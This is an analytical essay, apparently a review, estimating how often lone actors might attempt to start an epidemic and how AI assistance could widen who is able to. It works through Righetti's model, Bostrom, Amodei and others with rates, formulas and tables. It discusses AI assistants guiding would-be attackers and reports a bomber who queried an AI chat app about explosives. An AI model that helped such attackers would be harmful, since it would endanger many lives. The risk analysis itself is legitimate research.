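Righetti's calculation from people's beliefs starts with the 210 million Americans of working age. Righetti uses the size of online communities to estimate that 0.05–0.5% of them hold misanthropic, radical environmentalist or apocalyptic views that could, in an extreme form, justify an epidemic. Perhaps 2–8% of that group would endorse the extreme form. Using jihadists and the far right in the United States as a guide, Righetti estimates that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of these extremists would act violently in a given year, and that 10–50% of those acts might be attempts to cause a pandemic. The median result is one attempt every ten years nationwide,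 or 0.0005 per million person-years. Righetti thinks this is too low because some attackers have no developed ideology, or find one after they have decided to kill.

The survey put the question to 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Their typical answers were about one in 100,000 for people with relevant expertise and one in 10 million for others. Two respondents gave answers that implied one in 1,000, but Righetti suspects that some people misread the question. Past predictions are another reason to discount the survey. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* reports that after the Aum attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years.

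 When that review (2019) appeared, about 25 years after the cult was active, no such attack had happened.

Righetti gives more weight to the reference classes than to the survey and settles on these rates, with 90% ranges in brackets. The last column multiplies each rate by the number of people.

| | People with the means to try | Rate per million person-years | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
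| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.045 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 2 |

These rates look high against Righetti's own evidence. The figure of 0.1 for assassination plots appears to be a mistake. There were 32 plots against American presidents in nearly 80 years, in an adult population averaging about 175 million. That is one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, and Righetti's appendix gives this lower figure. The appendix's overall estimate is 0.001 per million, with a range of 0.0002 to 0.02, so the model's rate of 0.03 for STEM graduates is 30 times that estimate and above the top of the range. The rate for PhDs, 0.3, is about the same as the rate at which commercial pilots deliberately crash their aircraft, although Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer than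 such crashes.

### Missing plots, imitation and small numbers

The best argument for the higher rates is that the public record misses most attempts. Together, these rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year, or roughly 80 in 30 years, but only 13 are known, so the record would have to miss about five in six. That is possible, because someone who works alone for a month and then gives up may leave no trace, and American police have no general duty to report plots they stop. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, while some specialists believed that more than ten people a year had such intentions, which is over 30 times the public rate. The specialists may have been relying on confidential cases, but outsiders can't check their estimate.

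Imitation makes attacks cluster, so any average rate will be too high for most years and too low for the worst ones. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no connection to a group carried out half of them. *Toxic Terror* (2016) reports that the FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. Hoaxes are far easier than attacks, but they show how quickly an idea can spread among people who had not acted on it before. In the Maryland database, Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State account for most of the peaks in attacks, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind.

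Chance also makes the rate uncertain. If researchers observe two relevant cases in 30 years, the true long-run average could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.3 cases per 30 years, an 18-fold range, even if the record is complete and every case is correctly classified. Doubts about reporting and imitation add to this uncertainty, so Righetti's hundredfold ranges for PhDs and STEM graduates are not too wide.

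### Whether expertise makes people more or less willing

Righetti's rates make a biology PhD ten times as likely to try as a STEM graduate. Amodei's argument about careers points the other way.

The data on perpetrators' education are inconclusive. Of the 541 people in the Maryland database of perpetrators, Binder has educational information on only 148. About 70% of those had at least some university education, and 54 had done some postgraduate study. But newspapers may be more likely to mention a suspect's education when the suspect is a doctor or a scientist. Binder concludes that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Only one of the 12 individuals who killed five or more people was known to have an advanced education.

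Studies of terrorists in general find more graduates than one might expect. According to CTC Sentinel, Bergen and a colleague examined 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university and all the masterminds had degrees. A later study of 335 extremists of various ideologies found that engineering was the most common subject among those who had been to university. However, educated planners are probably overrepresented in large, successful attacks, and engineering degrees do not provide training in handling viruses.

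Righetti's case for a positive link relies more on incentives. Biologists are more likely to think of a virus as a weapon, and they have better reason to expect success. A project that would take three months and succeed one time in five is more tempting than one that would take a year and succeed one time in a hundred.

This argument is compatible with Amodei's. The rate of attempts to cause mass death with a virus is the share of people who want mass death multiplied by the share of those who would choose a virus. If biologists were one-fifth as likely as other graduates to want mass death, but fifty times as likely to choose a virus if they did, they would still attempt it ten times as often. (Both numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either.) A capable AI assistant might make other people who want mass death more likely to choose a virus, as biologists would be, by suggesting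 it or making success seem likely. The difference between experts and everyone else in intent to use a virus could then shrink along with the difference in skill.

Which lone actors matter most today depends on whether the correlation is positive or negative. Righetti estimates that about 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 STEM graduates and 49,000 others could make a known virus and get past the practical obstacles, including the police. Multiplying those numbers by different rates of intent gives the following shares of attempts by people able to carry them out.

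| Assumed intent | PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Such attempts per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates | 65% | 30% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 0.03 per million for everyone | 13% | 58% | 29% | 0.5 |
| 0.003 for PhDs, 0.03 for everyone else | 1% | 66% | 32% | 0.5 |

With Righetti's rates, most of the danger from lone actors comes from a small number of highly trained people rather than the "many weak individuals" of the popular argument. If intent is the same in every group, graduates without a doctorate account for the largest share of the danger, and the share from PhDs falls to about an eighth. The tenfold difference in intent is a judgement based on a few cases and a survey, so the ranking of lone actors by danger is much less certain than their ranking by skill.

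### How quickly would-be attackers give up

A month of effort is rarely enough to cause mass death, and Righetti estimates that half of the remaining attackers drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. Of those who last one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The estimate for a year ranges from 2% to 30%.

The estimate draws partly on case histories. Hadshar found that at least 46% of 13 CBRN plots lasted three months and 23% lasted a year. Among 14 lone-actor plots after September 11, mostly with explosives, the figures were 67% and 7%. Arrests ended many of these plots, so some plotters would have continued longer. But case histories seldom include people who quietly lose interest, which makes plotters look more persistent. Righetti also looked at dieters and people with New Year's resolutions as a rough check. About 48% of people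 with resolutions were still keeping them after a year, far more than the 8% estimated for attackers.

Novices who give up early pose less risk because they need time to learn. In the survey, the median estimate of a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combines these estimates with the drop-out rate and finds that the people who persist for at least a year, about a twelfth of those who start, account for 63% of the expected successes.

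Faster learning would therefore matter a great deal. In Righetti's illustration, ten people are willing to work for one month, and two of them would continue for three. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow enough attempts for a 50% chance. The expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI let everyone fit three months of attempts into one, the expected number would rise to 5, mostly because of the eight people who would otherwise stop too soon. But an assistant that only helped people already prepared to spend a year would not improve most would-be attackers' chances of success.

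Persistence also affects the comparison between lone actors and groups. Hadshar's list contains seven organisations since 1970 that did or might have wanted a pandemic weapon, about one every eight years. Righetti's rates imply some 20 times as many attempts by lone actors. If we count only lone actors who continue for a year, and assume that all seven groups would have persisted that long, the ratio falls to less than two to one. With the appendix's lower rate of 0.001 per million, a lone actor would make a year-long attempt only about once in 55 years, roughly as often as groups like Aum Shinrikyo have appeared since 1970.

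## The argument from a few people who would destroy everything

The best-known case for guarding against individuals first accepts that very few people want mass death. It holds that a few are enough once the means are widespread:

1. Some small fraction of people would cause a catastrophe if they could.
2. Technology is giving more and more people the means.
3. Threats of punishment do not deter the people in that fraction.
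4. So if access becomes wide enough, someone will very probably cause a catastrophe.

Few critics deny that such people exist. They mostly dispute the second premise, and the argument also depends heavily on what counts as "wide enough".

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes the argument with a thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

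Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and others would eventually have made the same discovery. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass and batteries, but nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would probably have destroyed many cities first. In Bostrom's optimistic version, society survives without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance.

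The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from this story, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

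Members of the residual need not want to kill everyone. If bombs were easy enough to make, hundreds of people with separate grudges could each destroy one city. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. But if the same five people could make a biological weapon in a year that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

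This biological example is the closest to the rest of the literature, and it requires a team. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among eight billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But a group needs a shared aim, and far fewer ideologies can supply one. If one person in a million would join such a plot, the chance that five people chosen at random would all join is one in 10^30. The team can therefore form only if such people find one another, or if a leader persuades or deceives the rest. Bostrom offers Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that would probably have used such a weapon. That is plausible for Aum, but Righetti notes that al-Qaeda directed its scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

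Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. His figure is a share of the population and Righetti's are yearly rates, but they are not far apart. Righetti's rate for people without a science degree, one in 100 million a year, comes to one in two million over fifty years of adult life, although that rate looks high given Righetti's own evidence. People who do not fear punishment may still avoid a difficult technology because they dislike failure. Some of the plotters who gave up on unconventional weapons went on to plan conventional attacks.

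### The chance of at least one attempt

Suppose N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of trying in any one year. Each person holds back for a year with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them hold back for T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT), which is very close to exp(−NpT) when p is small. So:

chance of at least one attempt ≈ 1 − exp(−NpT)

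The product NpT is the expected number of attempts. With p at one in 100 million, the formula gives these results.

| Able people | Expected attempts per year | Chance of an attempt in 1 year | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

People who make this argument often add that it need only happen once. That is a good reason for alarm if a hundred million people are able to destroy everything, but it adds nothing if only ten thousand are. With ten thousand, the chance of at least one attempt in fifty years is half a percent, which is almost exactly the expected number of attempts.

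Attempts can also fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the exponent becomes NpsT. For a hundred million people whose attempts succeed once in a thousand times, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% in a year and about 1% in ten years. It is easy to overstate the risk by accident, by counting everyone with access to the tools in N and then treating them all as experts. If N includes everyone who might try, s is small, and if N includes only people who would probably succeed, N is small.

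John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, applied essentially this formula to the survival of civilisation. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), he shows that the median time to the first attempt is about 0.7 / (Np) years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives the example of 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a year. The median survival time is then 231 years, or 23 years with 30,000 such biologists.

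Both of Sotos's inputs are questionable. At Righetti's rate for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million, the 3,000 biologists would give a median of about 770 years, and that rate is for attempts to start an epidemic, most of which would fall far short of ending civilisation. As a guide to N, Sotos counted about 1.6 million people who had published papers on genetic techniques over eight years, about 180,000 of whom had written at least five. Sotos accepts that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and being able to write papers in a field is far from being able to end civilisation with it.

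Uncertainty about p makes an attempt less likely than the average value of p would suggest. Suppose there are a hundred million able people, and p is equally likely to be one in 10 million or one in a billion. Putting the average of those rates into the formula gives a 99% chance of an attempt within a year. The correct figure is 55%, because there is a 50% chance that the lower rate is the true one, and at that rate the chance of an attempt is only about 10%. Imitation also makes a year with no attempts more likely. If attempts average one a year but come in clusters of five, the chance of any in a given year falls from 63% to 18%, although a year with a cluster has five attempts that could succeed.

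The formula also helps to explain Bostrom's surprising claim that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a technology that does not yet exist would take one willing person or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5–10% of a range covering three to six powers. His estimate applies where almost anyone can use the technology, but while NpT is small, halving the number of willing people halves the risk.

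### Ability without expertise

Bostrom imagines a discovery that makes destruction easy. In Amodei's version, the weapon is still hard to make, but AI provides the skill that people lack. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned some 25 years earlier that new technologies would empower "extreme individuals". Sotos argued in 2021 that narrow "savant" software would be enough to increase the number of people capable of such destruction.

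Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation between ability and motive by giving a disturbed loner the skill of a virologist. He worries less about models revealing particular facts than about them guiding an average person through a long process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

An invented example shows how much this argument depends on the correlation. Suppose 10,000 experts can cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in any year. AI then gives the same ability to 10 million other people, who are ten times as likely to try. Expected attempts rise from 0.00001 a year to 0.1, a ten-thousandfold increase. The larger number of people accounts for a factor of a thousand, and their greater willingness for only ten. If experts were instead ten times more willing than the newcomers, which is Righetti's ratio between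 biology PhDs and STEM graduates, expected attempts would still rise a hundredfold. Amodei's argument therefore depends on AI making a very large number of people able to cause a catastrophe, and not on the disputed claim that experts are unusually harmless.

Amodei also says the best objection to the argument is that people may not use the ability AI gives them. Most individual attackers are disturbed, and their choices are hard to predict. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. Even with an AI's help it could take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. Amodei adds that methods of murder spread almost like fads. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting became more common later, but no change in technology explains the shift.

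Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because the motive "only has to materialize once". Loners' motives can change for no reason, and the September 11 hijackers show that ideological terrorists will spend a great deal of time on an attack. Advances in biology might also make attacks more selective, which would attract people who do not want to kill indiscriminately.

That last point depends on NpT being large. If each person able to attack had a one in 100 million chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt within five years would be 5% with a million such people and 39% with ten million. Amodei's prediction is fairly cautious. He thinks attacks will probably not follow immediately once they become widely possible, but that with millions of people able to carry them out over a few years, there is a serious risk of a major one. The hijackers are a weaker example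 than they seem, since al-Qaeda had patience and money and still mostly chose other weapons. The comparison with fads is consistent with biological attacks remaining unfashionable for decades or becoming much more common after a single famous case.

Amodei worries more about large, established actors than lone ones seizing power, because doing so requires overcoming everyone else. He thinks small actors matter more for destruction when attack is much easier than defence.

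### Who wants to kill everyone

An omnicidal actor wants to kill everyone, or nearly everyone. In *Agential Risks*, Émile Torres (2016), a philosopher who studies human extinction, asks who would press a "doomsday button" if every person on Earth had one. To cause extinction deliberately, someone would have to want everyone else's death and accept their own. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and still be part of it.

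Torres's typology, which two papers in 2018 developed further, includes superintelligent AI and rogue states along with three kinds of private actor:

- **Apocalyptic terrorists** believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved.
- **Ecoterrorists** of the most extreme kind want to save the planet from humanity.
- **Idiosyncratic actors** have private motives, such as revenge for bullying.

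Torres thinks the idiosyncratic actors may be the most numerous potential threat, but there is little evidence that they would press the button. Torres thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 plausibly would have, but killing schoolmates is weak evidence of a wish to kill everyone. Pressing a button also takes no work, so the thought experiment leaves out the effort of carrying out an attack, which is where most plots fail.

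Torres found no notable group that combined suicide with omnicide. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed only themselves, while Aum Shinrikyo expected its followers to survive the coming war. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a radical environmental group, RISE, that wanted to kill humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. They also note that a strict form of utilitarianism that aims only to reduce suffering could justify ending all human life, but they know of no violent group that has adopted it. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in the near to medium term.

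Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later added a classification by aim: killing a large share of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. Classifying people by aim is more useful for estimating risk, because people with the same ideology may want different amounts of destruction. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology, wanted to end industrial society rather than the human species. An estimate that counts only omnicidal actors would miss people like him and so understate how many people might knowingly cause a catastrophe.

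A recent case seems close to Torres's description. On May 17, 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injured four people and killed a 25-year-old man whom the authorities believe to be the bomber. Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025) reports that the FBI described his views as nihilistic and possibly antinatalist (antinatalists think it wrong to have children). According to the Associated Press (2025), he wrote of his belief that the world should not be populated. A federal complaint described in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) alleges that he asked an AI chat application about explosives months before the bombing.

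The bombing shows that someone with such a belief can turn to serious violence and may consult an AI system along the way. It doesn't show that AI made the attack possible. The complaint records a question but not whether the answer helped, and it accuses another man of supplying the materials. The bombing also doesn't show that the bomber would have killed everyone if he could. A fertility clinic is an obvious target for someone who objects to births, and an antinatalist can want humanity to die out without wanting to kill anybody. One case also provides very little evidence about p.

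### Motive without means

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues against the second premise in *Exaggerating the risks*. He criticises the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 2100 at one in 30. Ord argues that as more people gain access to biotechnology, the chance grows that one of them has malign intent. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, and he asks what will happen when the people able to cause a global pandemic include members of such a group.

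Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments". Aum's history is evidence of motive, but Ord needs to show that biotechnology will soon give people with that motive the means to destroy humanity. Thorstad also denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, which fits Carus's conclusion that it wanted to seize control of Japan. Thorstad further objects that Ord describes the size of the Soviet biological programme without saying how far it fell short. An expert Thorstad quotes says that twenty years of work produced no weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a contagious agent could be useless on a battlefield and still cause a terrible epidemic.

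A commenter on Thorstad's essay replies that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is now. Nobody could have direct evidence of that yet. Another commenter notes that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect is unclear. Neither reply supports a figure as high as one in 30. Thorstad is right that a growing number of people does not justify such a figure without an estimate of what those people could do.

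The economist Robin Hanson (2018) makes a related objection to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson has never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, though many people say they can. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. This does not refute Bostrom's hypothesis, since the hypothesis concerns a technology that might appear suddenly. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake is a good reason not to rule out surprises, but no reason to expect one in any particular decade. Nielsen leaves open whether we live in a vulnerable world or a friendly one, in which such a technology is extremely unlikely.

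Thorstad's objection also matters less for smaller catastrophes. Ord and Thorstad are arguing about the end of humanity's prospects. The means of causing an epidemic that kills 10,000 people are much less speculative, and the perpetrators need not want to kill everyone, so the argument from a few people is easier to support.

### Malice and competence

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that many people have both the malice and the competence to cause mass death. Multiplying small fractions gives his doubt some support. If one person in a million has the malice, one in ten thousand has the competence and the two are unrelated, then one person in ten billion has both, so the expected number alive today is less than one. That number is lower still if competent people are less likely to be malicious.

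Evidence that many terrorists are well educated does not refute Pinker. As Amodei observes, if an attack requires great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people are unusually peaceful. Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and Ivins show that skilled people are sometimes violent, but neither used a contagious weapon, and Amodei thinks neither could have made one.

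Amodei's main reply is that Pinker is right about the past but that AI could change this. If AI raised the competent share from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the invented example would contain about 80 malicious and competent people instead of fewer than one. Whether AI could do this depends on what competence includes. A chatbot can most obviously supply knowledge, but a would-be mass killer also has to keep working for months, recover from failures and avoid telling anyone. Better answers to technical questions do little for someone who lacks that discipline. An AI agent that did most of the work itself would weaken Pinker's argument more, because its user would need less patience as well as less skill.

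## A worked estimate for lone actors, and how AI changes who dominates it

Righetti's model, which supplied many of the figures above, is an attempt to answer a question that capability tests leave open. If a trial shows that AI helps more people to make a virus, how much likelier does an epidemic become? The model covers a single scenario, in which a lone actor makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Expected deaths per year are the product of six factors:

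number of people × laboratory success × operational success × rate of intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

This is the basic formula with the chance of success split into three parts. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for wet-lab biology PhDs, STEM graduates and everyone else, then adds the results for the three groups.

### The six factors

To estimate how many people could make an attempt, Righetti starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant PhDs that the United States produces each year. Righetti counts 16 years' worth, because earlier years produced fewer and old skills go out of date, and assumes that 60% of these people could afford an attempt. Scaling up to the whole world gives nearly 100,000 people, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. The same method gives 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

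**Laboratory success** is the chance that someone with the right equipment, and no police to worry about, could make a known virus, averaged over people who give up at different points. The evidence is thin, and the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Survey answers, combined with the drop-out rates described earlier, imply about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. Error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, suggest 13% and 0.02%. Righetti settles on 20% for PhDs (with a 90% range of 5–50%) and 1% for STEM graduates (0.1–4%). STEM graduates outnumber PhDs by more than 130 to one, but those who would succeed in the laboratory outnumber successful PhDs by only about seven to one.

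**Operational success.** Someone who can do the laboratory work must still get past everything that a laboratory trial leaves out, including the police. Righetti draws on other crimes. Only two of the 32 plots against American presidents injured their target, whereas 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. People who manage difficult laboratory work are probably more capable or determined than most criminals, so their chances should be better than average. One reviewer of the model was less sure, because a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a secret. The model uses a probability of success of about two-thirds for PhDs and one-third for everyone else.

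In the report's summary, Righetti labels these last numbers as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". That must be a slip, because a more detailed table gives nearly the same numbers as success rates, and the text explains why PhDs should do better than others. The label matters because, if two-thirds of PhDs failed and two-thirds of everyone else succeeded, STEM graduates would already be the largest source of attacks without help from AI.

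**Rate of intent.** The yearly rates are the ones discussed earlier.

Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic at 20%, with a range of 10–40%. The 20% is rounded from 16%, the product of a 40% chance that some known virus could start an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Part of the reasoning is private because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't check this factor as well as the others.

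**Deaths.** Natural epidemics give an average of about 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

### A hypothetical AI

Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In the first, a three-month laboratory trial with 100 STEM graduates, those with the best available models succeed 10 percentage points more often than those with the internet and models from 2023. In the second, STEM graduates use the AI to write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists scores 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 exercise. The estimate assumes no added safeguards because its purpose is to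 show what safeguards would be worth.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Yearly intent, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

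Only the first of the two tests directly affects these numbers. Righetti leaves operational success unchanged, reasoning that help with planning roughly offsets the lower natural ability of the people AI brings in. The estimate doubles intent outside the PhD group, on the judgement that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Three of the eleven reviewers considered that too speculative and left intent unchanged.

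Righetti ran 100,000 simulations with these factors and their ranges. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters read a draft and made their own estimates. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, before | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
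| Righetti, after | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers, before | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| All eleven reviewers, after | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Six experts alone, before | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Six experts alone, after | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year is a long-run average. In almost every year nobody would die, but about once a century an epidemic might kill millions.

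The reviewers' baseline figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read the draft first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The estimates differ more on the effect of AI. Expected deaths rise sevenfold in Righetti's estimate, fourfold in the median of all the reviewers and by only 40% in the median of the experts. One reviewer did not see AI solving a lone attacker's technical problems at all, while another thought its effect would be stronger than most people expect.

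In another scenario, AI or some other tool also helps identify more dangerous viruses. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths then rises to 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic kills more people.

### Which lone actors the attacks come from

Righetti does not calculate each group's share of the attacks, but it follows from multiplying the first four factors for each group. The table below shows the results, with 67% and 33% taken as two-thirds and one-third.

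| | PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able people, before | 20,000 | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| Able people, after | 40,000 | 733,000 | 667,000 |
| Attacks per century, before | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Attacks per century, after | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Share of attacks, before | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of attacks, after | 17% | 63% | 19% |

Before the hypothetical AI, most of the expected attacks come from PhDs, as in the earlier calculation. Afterwards, more than 80% come from people without a relevant doctorate. Successful attempts by PhDs double, but attacks by STEM graduates rise 22-fold, because their laboratory success rate rises elevenfold and their intent doubles. STEM graduates account for 69% of the increase and PhDs for 10%.

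In the simulations, the number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups with low rates of intent.

The point values give a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.17% before and 1.4% after, and expected yearly deaths of 4,300 before and 35,000 after. These are higher than the simulated medians for two reasons. First, the summary rounds some inputs upwards. With the values in Righetti's more detailed tables, the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% before and 1.1% after, almost exactly the simulated results. The shares are close to those from the rounded inputs, with PhDs falling from 76% to 21% and STEM graduates rising from 20% to 61%. Second, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. The median reflects the middle of the range from 100,000 to 10 million on a scale of powers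 of ten, which is only 1 million.

The difference matters because expected harm is an average, not a median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed shape, Righetti's ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year before and between 40,000 and 80,000 after. Under the model's own assumptions, a company that used the medians of 2,000 and 14,000 as expected harm would understate the risk severalfold.

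### What would put PhDs back in the lead

After the hypothetical AI, able STEM graduates outnumber able PhDs by about 18 to one, so PhDs remain the larger source of attacks only if their rate of intent is more than about 18 times as high. Before AI, just over three times as high is enough. Righetti assumes that the rate is ten times as high before AI and five times as high after. The next table shows how the shares depend on this ratio if the rate for others stays at a third of the rate for STEM graduates.

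| PhDs' intent relative to STEM graduates' | PhDs' share before | STEM share before | PhDs' share after | STEM share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18% | 61% | 4% | 74% |
| 5 times | 53% | 35% | 17% | 63% |
| 10 times | 69% | 23% | 30% | 54% |
| 18 times | 80% | 15% | 43% | 44% |
| 100 times | 96% | 3% | 81% | 15% |

AI changes which group leads only if the ratio is between about three and 18. STEM graduates lead with or without AI if the ratio is lower, and PhDs do if it is higher. The last row is plausible, since the typical survey answers reported earlier for experts and others differ by a factor of 100. Righetti has reasons to distrust those answers, but anyone who accepts them should expect most attacks to keep coming from trained biologists. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to violence, while two argued that they were more likely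 to.

Scaling every group's rate of intent by the same factor does not change the groups' shares of the risk. The rate for STEM graduates looked about 30 times too high against Righetti's own evidence. If all the rates are too high by that factor, the medians fall to roughly 70 expected deaths a year before and 470 after, but the estimate still shows AI moving the risk towards less-trained people. If only the rates for the two less-trained groups are too high, however, PhDs account for the largest share both before and after.

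STEM graduates would also overtake PhDs with less uplift than Righetti's scenario assumes. They draw level when their laboratory success rate reaches 3%, whether or not AI also doubles PhDs' success and STEM graduates' intent. This low threshold makes one weak step in the model less serious. Righetti adds the trial's 10 percentage points to the whole group's success rate, but the trial lasts three months, and by the model's own drop-out rates only about a third of would-be attackers would keep going that long. If AI helped nobody who stopped sooner, the group's success rate would rise by about three points, to roughly 4%, and STEM graduates would still lead narrowly.

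Ranking the groups by expected deaths could give a different order from ranking them by attacks. Righetti gives every group the same chance of starting an epidemic and the same average number of deaths. But both the experts and the superforecasters among the reviewers thought the chance of an epidemic varied between groups, and one reviewer expected that PhDs could cause a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as STEM graduates. If an attack by a PhD killed only four times as many people on average as one by a STEM graduate, PhDs would again account for more expected deaths than STEM graduates, even after the hypothetical AI. If it killed ten times as many, PhDs would account for about two-thirds of all expected deaths.

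The estimate also multiplies skill by intent, so an error in one magnifies the effect of an error in the other. When Righetti raises only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When only their intent rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Making both changes raises the total above 100,000.

### The survey behind the inputs

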